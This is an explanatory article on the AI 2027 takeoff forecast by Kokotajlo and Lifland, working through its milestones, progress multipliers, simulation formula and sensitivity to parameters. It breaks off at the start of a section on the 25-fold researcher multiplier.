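# The AI 2027 takeoff model: from automated coding to superintelligence

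## The forecast and its four milestones

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 onwards. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until mid-2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month, and has two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down. In the racing version, OpenBrain has AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027 and its best researchers by August. By December it has a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. When they published the scenario, the authors regarded 2027 as the single most likely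 year for such systems, though their median dates were somewhat later.

Five research supplements support the AI 2027 scenario. One of them, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), covers takeoff, the period from the automation of AI research coding to AI far beyond human ability. It takes the scenario's date for automated coding, March 2027, as given and estimates how long the rest of takeoff would last. The median estimate is about one year, with wide error margins. Kokotajlo and Lifland each chose some of the model's parameters, and the result is closer to Kokotajlo's views than to Lifland's. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and published a larger model to replace it.

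Without this step, automated coding would still be an important tool, but the rest of the scenario would not follow within the year.

### Why the model counts software only

AI systems improve when companies use more computing power ("compute") or find algorithms and data that get more ability from the same compute. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* estimates that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from algorithms.

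A software-driven intelligence explosion is very rapid AI improvement that comes mainly from software. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop behind it into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds up to more research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. If the links are strong enough, each trip round the loop takes less time than the one before, even without new chips. If they are weak, fully automating AI research would still speed up progress, but progress would not keep accelerating. So a person can believe that AI research will soon run without humans and still doubt that superintelligence will follow quickly. Davidson treats these as separate questions, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's supplement is about the second, how quickly superintelligence follows.

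The forecast leaves out hardware improvements because software improvements feed back into AI research faster. A company can use a better algorithm in training almost immediately, but factories need time to produce a better chip in quantity. The model therefore holds OpenBrain's compute for training and experiments fixed once coding is automated. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland calls this the key simplification. It makes the forecast slower, since real companies would keep buying chips. It also means that a growing population of AI researchers has to share a fixed amount of compute for experiments, and much of the later argument is about how much that would slow them down.

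### The four milestones

The first milestone is the superhuman coder (SC). A company has one when it could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's top coder. These are the coding tasks involved in AI research, including building and running experiments but not deciding which experiments are worth running. Speed is measured by how long a task takes, excluding time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so the AI need not write or think 30 times as fast as a human. The agents must also cover enough specialities to be 30 times as fast as other top coders with different skills.

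The 5% is roughly the share of compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI companies to be spending on automated research by then. The number of human researchers is a projection from 2025 trends that ignores automation, because otherwise a company could reach the milestone by firing researchers.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same requirements as the SC, but for the whole job of the best human AI researcher. The main addition is research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Since coding is part of research, the SC cannot arrive after the SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the two arrive together because coding is the last missing skill. They estimate that OpenBrain, with computing power equal to ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2027, could use 5% of it to run a workforce equivalent to 50,000 agents, each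 working at 30 times the rate of the best humans.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) keeps the speed and the numbers and raises the quality. Its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one at the same company, measured on a logarithmic scale. So if the best researcher's work is worth *k* times the median researcher's, the SIAR's work is worth *k* squared times the best researcher's. For example, if *k* is 4, the SIAR's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's. These ratios measure the value of the labour before any shortage of compute limits what it can achieve.

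Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the comparison to every cognitive task. At each task, the AI's lead over the best human professional is twice the best professional's lead over the median professional. This median is taken across the whole field rather than within one highly selective company, so the gap being doubled is wider. The last two definitions therefore depend on how much better top people are than typical ones. For AI research, the authors could estimate that difference only from small surveys.

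### The numbers

The model uses two estimates for each gap between milestones. The human-only time is how long the company's human researchers would take to cross the gap without help from the new AI, additional hardware or more training compute. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI is worth five weeks without any AI from after 2024. In the case without AI help, researchers can still experiment on newer AI or use it as a source of training data, but they can't use it to write code or choose what to investigate.

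| Milestone | Median date if SC arrives in March 2027 (80% interval) | Date in the scenario | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 15% chance of no time at all; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
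| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | n/a | 2,000 |

The human-only medians add up to 118 years of research, though the sum is only a rough guide. By the median dates, that research takes 13 months. A simulation converts the human-only times into calendar time, with the multiplier rising steadily between milestones.

The estimate of about a year from the SC to superintelligence is the middle of a very broad range. The model gives a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence arrives within about three months of the SC, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes until after 2100. Even this range understates Kokotajlo and Lifland's doubts, because they ran out of time to model the uncertainty in the multipliers and entered them as single numbers. They also asked professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch to estimate the first two gaps, and got longer estimates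 for both. The forecasters' median date for the SAR was October 2027, and they allowed a year from there to the SIAR, compared with the supplement's median of under four months.

The scenario reaches SAR a month later than the forecast's median and superintelligence four months earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they kept adjusting their forecasts after fixing the story's timetable, and that given the uncertainty they find the story's dates nearly as plausible as the medians. On AXRP, Lifland adds that changing the speed of takeoff in the story would have required a lot of rewriting. He says the forecast had some influence on the spacing of the milestones but mainly explains the authors' reasoning. The story was not simply written up from the model's results, so the supplement is best read as an argument that the story's pace is plausible.

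### Four kinds of speedup

A statement such as "AI makes the lab three times faster" can refer to at least four very different quantities.

Coding speedup is how many times faster programming gets done. Labour uplift is how many times more research labour the staff effectively supply across all their activities. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it as the factor X at which a company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but staff who do everything, including meetings and thinking, X times as fast. Having X times as many staff would be worth much less. The progress multiplier, as above, is the resulting speedup in software improvement at fixed compute. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they used to, counting both compute growth and software improvement.

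A 2026 case shows how the numbers shrink from one step to the next. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, calculated what this would imply if all the new code were as good as the old.

1. The coding speedup is 8.
2. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. Kwa uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power equal to its share. Labour uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.
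3. Labour is only one input to software progress, because researchers must also test their ideas on a limited supply of machines. Redwood Research's best guess gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. With compute unchanged, the progress multiplier is 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8.
4. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which go no faster than before. Overall acceleration is then 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5.

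The same situation therefore yields figures of 8, 2.8, 1.8 and 1.5. The weights in the third and fourth steps are judgements. Redwood Research also considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the progress multiplier to about 1.4 or 2.1. Kokotajlo and Lifland credit software with half of AI progress instead of two thirds, which would lower the overall acceleration to 1.4.

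A company that reports doubling its overall pace of AI progress is describing a much bigger change than one that reports doubling its staff's productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the labour uplift has to be the square of the progress multiplier. She estimates that doubling the overall pace takes a labour uplift of between 4 and 9, and more once the easier discoveries are used up.

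The SC shows the same shrinkage on a larger scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster, counting the number and quality of copies as well as their speed, and from this they derive a progress multiplier of only 5. They give no figure for labour uplift, but Redwood Research's weights would put it at about 19. If training compute kept growing at its old rate and supplied half of all progress, the overall acceleration would be about 3. The model holds compute constant, so it uses only the progress multiplier out of these four measures.

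## How the simulation turns decades of research into months

The takeoff model turns 118 years of human research into about one calendar year by dividing the time humans would need by how much AI speeds up progress. In Lifland's example on AXRP, if humans alone would need three years to cross a gap and AI makes software progress five times as fast, the company crosses it in three fifths of a year.

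The division works only if the human-only time and the multiplier apply to the same stretch of research. Discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so a lab that permanently doubles its research productivity will not improve its software at twice the old rate forever. Lifland concedes that he and his colleagues overlooked this in their separate forecast of when the SC would arrive. He argues that the takeoff model avoids the mistake because the human-only time for each gap already accounts for the growing difficulty. The multiplier then only has to measure how much faster AI-assisted researchers progress than unaided ones facing the same problems.

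Lifland's example leaves out the rise in the multiplier while the company crosses the gap.

### The formula

Each run of the simulation has three steps.

1. It draws a human-only time, H, for each gap from the range that Kokotajlo and Lifland consider possible.
2. It starts the multiplier at the first milestone's value, m₁, and raises it to the next milestone's value, m₂, as the company crosses the gap.
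3. It adds up the calendar time this takes and moves on to the next gap.

The medians and intervals come from many such runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify in a footnote that the multiplier rises exponentially, so each equal share of the work raises it by the same factor. In the first gap, where it goes from 5 to 25, it is about 11 when half the work is done, compared with 15 if it rose linearly. If humans alone would need four years to do the research in this gap, the first two years' worth takes a little over three months and the last two about six weeks.

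A short derivation gives the calendar time for any gap. Let p be the share of the work already done, from 0 to 1. The multiplier at that point is m₁ × (m₂/m₁)^p. A small slice of the work, dp, would take humans H × dp years, and with AI it takes that long divided by the current multiplier. Adding up all the slices (integrating from 0 to 1) gives the calendar time T:

T = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

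Here ln is the natural logarithm. The first factor, H/m₁, is how long the gap would take if the AI never improved along the way. The rest of the formula shortens that time to account for the improvement. For the first gap, H/m₁ is 4/5, or 0.8 years, and the rest is (1 − 0.2)/1.61, or about one half, so T is 0.40 years.

The table applies the formula to the median human-only times. The last column gives the medians Kokotajlo and Lifland report from their simulation. The two columns before it are calculated here from their inputs.

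| Gap | Human-only time (years) | Multiplier | Calendar time by the formula (years) | Equivalent constant multiplier | Simulated median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 64 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 594 | 0.16 |
| All three | 118 | 5 to 2,000 | 0.85 | 138 | see below |

In the simulation, 118 years of research take a little over ten months, partly because the multiplier rises within each gap. If it changed only when the company reached a milestone, the same inputs would give 1.9 years, more than a year longer.

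The first gap contains about 3% of the research but takes nearly half of the ten months, because AI help is weakest there. The first doubling of the multiplier, from 5 to 10, requires 1.7 human-only years of research and takes about three months, while the last, from 1,000 to 2,000, requires 32 human-only years and takes about eight days. That is about 18 times as much research, but it goes 200 times as fast.

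On average, then, each doubling takes about 0.73 times as long as the one before. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which compares this model with its successor, gives a ratio of about 0.7, based on the model's assumption about diminishing returns. If the ratio is below 1, progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware. If the work per doubling more than doubled each time, the ratio would be above 1 and the multiplier would grow more and more slowly.

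### Checking the formula against the published results

Jurkovic and Lifland released the code for the forecasts in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, with a separate script for takeoff and a file of parameters that anyone can change. The interpolation is worth checking because a physicist who blogs as titotal found a bug in the interpolation of the companion forecast, which estimates when the SC will arrive. Fixing it pushed back the median arrival by about nine months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

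The published takeoff results agree well with the formula. The only visible difference in the table is for the first gap, where the formula gives 0.40 years and the simulation gave 0.3. They differ because in 15% of runs the SC is already an SAR, so the gap takes no time. Including those runs lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years, which the formula converts into 0.34 years. For the 90th percentile of this gap, the formula gives about 0.96 years and the simulation gave 0.95.

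Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the simulation interpolates the speedup "over time", which could mean that the multiplier rises by the same factor each month rather than with each share of the work. If it did, the last two gaps would be 0.19 and 0.11 years. The published medians are 0.3 and 0.16 years, so the multiplier must rise with the work done.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the upper end of the 80% interval for the second gap, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 5.6. The human-only time at that percentile is 380 years, which the formula converts to 5.9 years. Their table of dates also has the SIAR arriving by 2034 at the same percentile, about seven years after the SC.

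### Why the total is longer than the sum of its parts

The median lengths of the three simulated gaps add up to 0.76 years, or nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the SC. The discrepancy is proportionally larger for the last gap, between the SIAR and superintelligence. Its median length is only two months, but the median dates for the two milestones are five months apart.

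Neither figure is wrong, because medians do not generally add up. When the distributions have long upper tails, the median of the total is usually larger than the sum of the medians. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one month. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one month, so the median for the whole project is 11 months.

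Takeoff has three stages, and one slow stage is enough to delay the end. This effect occurs because the lengths of the stages are only partly correlated in the simulation. It would disappear if a run with a slow first stage always had equally slow later ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland set a correlation of 0.8 between the first human-only time and the quantity from which they calculate the second, and the third stage has a large source of uncertainty of its own.

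Lifland describes the same effect in his more recent forecasts. His median dates for automated coding and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years. The human-only times have the same problem. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman adds their medians to get "well over a century", but warns in a footnote that this is probably not a valid way to get a median for the total. The true median is probably higher than 118 years. The formula's ten months is therefore useful for seeing how the model responds to changes, but the model's own median is 13 months.

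### How much the answer depends on the multipliers

Lifland says that the result is "very sensitive" to the parameters, and the formula shows which ones matter. The next table contains separate calculations made to show this, not output from the AI 2027 simulation. Each row keeps the median human-only times and changes the multipliers. In rows with a ceiling, the multiplier rises to the ceiling over the gap in which it would otherwise have passed it, then stays there.

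| Multipliers | SC to SAR (years) | SAR to SIAR (years) | SIAR to ASI (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the forecast | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| All halved | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Never above 250 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| Never above 100 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| Never above 25 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Never above 10 | 0.58 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Always 5 | 0.80 | 3.8 | 19 | 24 |

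Halving every multiplier exactly doubles every duration, because the ratio of m₂ to m₁ stays the same and only the starting speed changes. With an SC in March 2027, superintelligence would arrive towards the end of 2028 instead of early that year. The takeoff would be meaningfully slower than in the scenario, but still very fast.

A ceiling on the multiplier can lengthen takeoff more, depending on where it is. Stopping at 250 instead of 2,000, the highest value in the forecast, would add less than three months, so a reader who rejects a 2,000-fold speedup can still get superintelligence in about a year. With a ceiling of 25, the value for the SAR, takeoff lasts five years. With a ceiling of 10 it lasts twelve, which would move superintelligence to 2039. In both of these cases, the last gap takes up more than three quarters of the time. The one-year forecast therefore depends on research continuing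 to speed up well after AI has matched the best human researchers at everything they do.

At the low end, reducing the SC's multiplier from 5 to 2.5, with the others unchanged, would lengthen the first gap from 0.40 years to 0.63. A ceiling of 250 would cause about the same delay, but that is a much larger disagreement about the numbers.

The time each gap takes is proportional to its human-only time, so if the first gap needs twice as much research, it takes twice as long. Errors in the two inputs can cancel. If the multipliers and the human-only times are both twice what they should be, the forecast is still right. In a comment on Newman's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research writes that he thinks the multipliers are too high but the human-only times are "somewhat too long". He thinks the first error matters more, so he expects a somewhat slower takeoff than the forecast, with a substantial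 chance of a much slower one.

### Where the long tail comes from

The multipliers are the same in every run, so they shrink long and short human-only times by the same proportion. Calendar time is therefore as uncertain as human-only time, measured as a ratio. The interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 human-only years. At multipliers of 250 to 2,000, the short end takes a day or two and the long end about 1,700 years.

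The 90th percentile for superintelligence lies beyond 2100 because the last gap alone can require more than about 44,000 human-only years of research, which is too much to finish this century even with the model's enormous speedups. The human-only times can get this long because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the later ones from the earlier ones, using a rule for diminishing returns that magnifies differences. When one of the rule's inputs rises from 5 years to 25, for example, the human-only time for the second gap rises from 19 years to nearly 400. The calculation for the third gap starts from that result and magnifies the difference again.

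The results are very lopsided, with many runs ending within about a year and a sizeable minority slowing down so much that they hardly end at all. The AI Futures Project later described its newer model as less "binary" than this one.

The lopsidedness is also easy to miss on a chart. Newman was puzzled that the ASI curve seemed to reach zero around the start of 2032 when the 90th percentile in the legend was after 2100. Commenters explained that the curve shows probability per year. After 2032 it stays below 1% a year, too low to see, but it continues far beyond the edge of the chart, and the yearly probabilities add up to a lot.

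Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the 90th percentile for the last gap is "probably too high", though they consider it conceivable that software progress on fixed hardware would slow dramatically before reaching superintelligence. The tail is better read as the chance of such a slowdown than as a forecast for the 22nd century.

### Two things the simulation leaves out

The simulation leaves out growth in compute and uncertainty about the multipliers. Jurkovic and Lifland acknowledge both omissions in the notes to the code and invite others to extend the model.

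Treating the multipliers as uncertain would widen the forecast in both directions. One of the authors' survey-based estimates of the SAR's multiplier had a 90% interval from 8 to 139, but the simulation uses 25 in every run. The later multipliers build on that number, since 250 is ten times 25 and 2,000 is eight times 250, so an error in it would carry through to the end. If those ratios stay the same, the formula gives a total of about 2.1 years when the SAR's multiplier is 8 and under four months when it is 139. The simulation leaves out this wide range, though it is small compared with the tail from the human-only times.

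Uncertainty about the multipliers raises the average takeoff time, because time varies with the inverse of the multiplier. If the true multipliers are equally likely to be half or double the assumed ones, takeoff takes either twice as long or half as long, and the average is 25% longer than the forecast. The median may not change much. A reader who only wants the most likely course of events could reasonably ignore this uncertainty, but anyone preparing for the extremes should expect a wider range of takeoff speeds, at both ends, than the simulation shows.

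More compute would shorten takeoff, since a company with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect an influx of compute to raise the multiplier, because AIs doing research would have a particular advantage over humans when using large amounts of compute.

Holding compute fixed matters more the longer takeoff lasts. It is a reasonable shortcut for a run that reaches superintelligence within a year, because a company has little time to build new data centres. Over decades, companies would add a great deal of hardware, so most of the distortion is in the slow runs. Many of the takeoffs that stall in the simulation would keep going if companies added new chips.

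The successor model, which allows compute to grow, supports this reading. The AI Futures Project attributes the model's lower probability of very slow takeoffs to that change. The group suspects that even the new model underestimates the chance of a takeoff within ten years, because its compute growth does not include the extra chips that AI could provide by improving hardware design, automating chip production and enlarging the economy.

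## From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

The first gap is between an AI that codes better than anyone and one that can do the whole job of a company's best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the first SC to have research taste around the 25th percentile of the company's researchers, so it mostly still needs better taste. The two inputs for this gap, about four years of human research and a fivefold speedup at the start, come from separate pieces of reasoning.

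### Four ways to get the missing skills

The four-year estimate summarises four cases. The last column of the table below uses the formula from the previous section, which converts each human-only year in this gap to about five weeks.

| What the step requires | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) | Calendar time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the first SC is already an SAR or very close | 15% | 0 | 0 |
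| New training environments that cost no more compute than the SC's | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) | 10 weeks |
| New training environments that cost substantially more compute | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months |
| A scientific advance | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months |

The argument for the first case is that people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. The best-known example is Moravec's paradox. Computers mastered chess long before they could walk or see as well as a small child. Research taste may likewise turn out to be no harder to automate than coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch two ways this could happen. Research and coding might be similar enough that training in one carries over to the other. Or great engineers and great scientists might share habits of planning and of noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

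In the next two cases, the SC lacks research skills because nobody trained it in them. The company would have to build new training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring the results. The AI might replicate a paper, try to beat the best published result, or predict an experiment's outcome before it runs. If its training data stops six months ago, it could try to predict the main breakthroughs since then. If such tasks need no more compute than the coding ones did, the company only has to design, build and test them, which might take human engineers one to four years. But they could need far more compute, for example if large teams of agents have to run big research projects that last for years of the agents' own time. On fixed hardware, the company would then have to wait until better algorithms reduced the compute enough to make the training feasible.

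In the last case, no amount of environment-building is enough. Research may require learning from very few examples in a way that programming does not, and that ability may depend on the AI's architecture and learning algorithm. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that overcoming this obstacle would take years, but not decades. Their precedent is the progress from AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players, to EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play. They say this took about a decade, though the two systems appeared about six years apart, in 2015 and 2021. Even so, the precedent is weaker than it looks, because compute and the number of researchers both grew rapidly in those years, and the human-only estimate holds both fixed.

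Combining the three slower cases gives a median of almost exactly four years and an 80% interval of roughly 1.4 to 13 years. The simulation uses 1.5 to 10 years, which lowers the upper end a little. Elsewhere in the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland give 20 years as the 90th percentile for the same quantity, which would mean two calendar years instead of one. The FutureSearch forecasters' range for this gap has a similar upper end of 2.1 calendar years.

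No survey or measurement supports the human-only times. Lifland told AXRP that they are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to even ask someone about them.

### The lack of ground truth

Kokotajlo and Lifland concede one serious difficulty with the training environments. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, but whether a piece of research contributes to its field is a matter of opinion, often for years. Without a reliable score that is easy to obtain ("ground truth"), a company has little to train on, and the supplement calls this potentially "a huge conceptual blocker".

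They answer that coding has the same problem. No automatic test shows whether code is secure, clean and faithful to what a scientist had in mind, yet an SC has to write such code. Whatever method worked there may work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering", and if it doesn't, the company is in the scientific case. Lifland extended this argument in a comment under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*. He argues that when a coding task takes a human months, its intermediate steps are about as hard to score as tasks in vaguer fields. He therefore doesn't expect AI to automate coding much earlier than fuzzier skills.

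This is a good argument for a short gap, but it implies that the SC itself is much harder to build. Newman draws that conclusion in his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, where he reads Lifland as saying that an SC would have to be close to a fully general AI. The takeoff forecast starts from the SC's arrival, so this difficulty instead affects the forecast of when coding will be automated. Newman also isn't sure that the fuzzy skills will carry over. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, he notes that large coding projects might not teach an AI to recognise a dead end, or might teach it to do so only in code.

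Kokotajlo and Lifland's second argument depends on the date. They think that most obstacles that could block an SAR in 2027 would have blocked an SC that year too. But an early SC could mean either that the general obstacles have been overcome or that coding was a special case, because data is plentiful and results are easy to score. Kokotajlo and Lifland give these same reasons for expecting AI to automate coding first. If coding was a special case, an SC that arrives earlier may be further behind in other skills.

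### From 100 times to five

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an SC makes coding about 100 times as fast. The rest of the research loop hardly changes, because experiments still have to run and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore ask how a lab could use almost unlimited coding labour to get more out of those slower parts.

| Factor | Reason | Range | Geometric mean |
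|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | One team can use most of the machines without leaving them idle | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | Extra engineering finds cheaper ways to test an idea | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | SCs catch bugs before launch, watch each run and stop it early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | Each run tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
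| Lack of diversity | Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Product | | | 5.8 |

The geometric mean is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which is the natural midpoint for numbers that multiply.

Flexible prioritisation is the largest factor and the least obvious. Companies split their machines among several teams partly because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if the best team's share of the machines rose from 20% to 100% today, the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast. With an SC, the team could launch each experiment soon after the last one finished, so they guess the same change would make it about 5 times as fast. The lab could then finish its most valuable project quickly before moving on to others. Without this factor, the product of the remaining factors is 2.8.

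Kokotajlo and Lifland round 5.8 down to 5, which they stress "is just a guess". The number could be higher, because their list leaves out some uses of an SC, such as building better training environments, and any help it gives with choosing experiments. But the time people spend thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than they expect, and the same method gives an implausibly high number for the SAR.

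### Amdahl's law

The usual objection to large speedups is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of them spent coding. If coding becomes 100 times as fast, those five weeks shrink to about eight hours, and the project still takes just over five weeks. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the lab's output. With coding 100 times as fast, the whole project would speed up fivefold only if coding had taken up 81% of the original time.

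In Second Thoughts, Newman doubts that coding takes up nearly that much of engineers' work, since they spend a lot of their time on other things. Automating 80% of their work would also produce much less than a fivefold speedup, because progress needs chips and data as well as talent.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. They imagine an AI that is far better than humans at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time, the law says the AI can at most double the speed of research. But the lab could learn more than twice as much in the same time, because each experiment would be worth more. The reply is correct and matters a great deal for the later milestones, but it barely applies to the SC, which excels at carrying out experiments and whose definition doesn't include choosing them.

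Newman made a similar point in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, arguing that skill at choosing experiments will probably come well after skill at running them. Lifland disagreed about "well after" and said the reply in the supplement was to a cruder version of the objection. Newman later withdrew his objection, after Greenblatt explained that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. By definition, an SAR has to beat the best humans at every task that would otherwise hold research up. An SC has to do this only for engineering tasks. Greenblatt accepts that uneven skills limit the speedup at this stage, but doubts that this makes a huge difference to the forecast.

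The SC can get around Amdahl's law by substituting code for other inputs. A lab with more code than it needs can use the surplus to reduce its need for other things, and all four positive factors in the table work this way. How far this can go depends on how easily code replaces the other inputs. Kwa considers two formulas that allow some replacement: the Cobb-Douglas function, introduced above, and constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which has a setting for how easily one input replaces another. The next table supposes that coding was half of the work and that its output rises 100-fold while the rest gets no help. The CES row uses an illustrative intermediate setting, (0.5 × 100^−0.5 + 0.5)^−2. The last column applies Redwood Research's labour weight of 0.55.

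| How coding combines with other work | Labour uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement (Amdahl's law) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Some replacement (CES) | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Easy replacement (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 3.5 |

None of the rows reaches a multiplier of 5. Cobb-Douglas would reach it if coding were 64% of the work instead of half, but it also implies that enough code could make up for a shortage of anything else, which can't be true without limit. The AI Futures Project's newer model gives a larger speedup. The project explains that the speedup at the model's coding milestone is inferred from the rest of the model, not set by hand. Lifland recalled on AXRP that unlimited coding in that model speeds up software progress about 15 times when research taste and experiment compute are fixed. A multiplier of 5 is therefore possible but probably high, and something between 2 and 4 looks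 easier to defend.

Greenblatt seems to be right that this matters less than it sounds. With a starting multiplier of 1.5, the lowest figure in the table, the formula gives this gap a median length of about eleven months instead of five. That delay would be substantial, but it would not turn a fast takeoff into a slow one, provided the multiplier still climbs to 25 on the way to the SAR.

### Multiplying the factors

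Multiplying the five factors assumes that they are independent, in two different senses.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10 for the product, which assumes that the errors in the five guesses are independent. If every factor were at the low end of its range, the product would be 1.9, and if every factor were at the high end, it would be 18. The right interval is probably wider than 3.4 to 10 but narrower than 1.9 to 18, because most of the factors depend on how well engineering can make up for scarce compute, which is unknown. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their real uncertainty is wider than their interval.

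The factors may also overlap, which would lower the central estimate. Smaller experiments and less waste both save compute, and some of those savings may be counted twice. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said large experiments lose little time to bugs because labs usually try them at a smaller scale first. A lab that already does this has less waste left to cut.

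Kokotajlo and Lifland found two signs of overcounting. When they extended their list of factors to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the product was 417, far above the 25 they settled on. In the same interviews, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their speedup estimates for individual factors multiplied to about 14 on average, compared with about 5 when the interviewers asked for the overall effect directly.

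The second sign is weaker than it seems. Only three of the five people estimated all four factors that Forethought asked about. One person's factors multiply to 1.9, in line with a direct estimate of 1.5 to 3. Another's multiply to about 1.5, well below a direct estimate of at least 3. The third person's multiply to between 400 and 20,000, against a direct estimate of 20, and this difference accounts for much of the gap between the averages. The questions also differed in scope, since most of the factors referred only to the experimental part of a project, while the direct question covered all AI progress, including progress from growing compute.

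The disagreement about individual factors is more damaging. Interviewees were asked about better prioritisation of people and machines, which is close to the supplement's largest factor. Their answers were 1.05, 1.2, "doesn't matter very much", about as much as removing all bugs, and 10 to 100. One interviewee thought that companies already use their chips very efficiently, at least for large experiments. If this factor were 1.1 instead of 2.12, the supplement's product would be 3. Interviewees also disagreed about small experiments. These need little compute and are mostly limited by coding time, so an SC could speed them up, but some methods work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2.

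The model also applies a single multiplier to all four cases at the start of this section, although an SC would not help equally in each. Building training environments is largely engineering, so the speedup could well exceed 5. If the multiplier started at 10 instead, two human-only years of that work would take about seven weeks rather than ten. Faster coding helps least when what is missing is a scientific idea. The multiplier might also not rise in that case, because the company would still have only an SC until someone had the idea. At a constant multiplier of 2, five human-only years would take two and a half years, compared with six months by the formula. The simulation uses a multiplier of 5 to 25 in every run, so it probably makes the easy cases slightly too slow and the hard ones much too fast.

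## How the 25-fold speedup from automated researchers was estimated

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 from a single list of guesses. For the superhuman AI researcher, they tried three methods. The first, another list of guesses, gave 417, which they set aside. The second built up an estimate from small surveys and gave 26. The third started from interviews with staff at AI companies and gave 24. They settled on a multiplier of 25.

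### The list that gave 417

The first method takes the SC's multiplier and lists what SARs would add to it.

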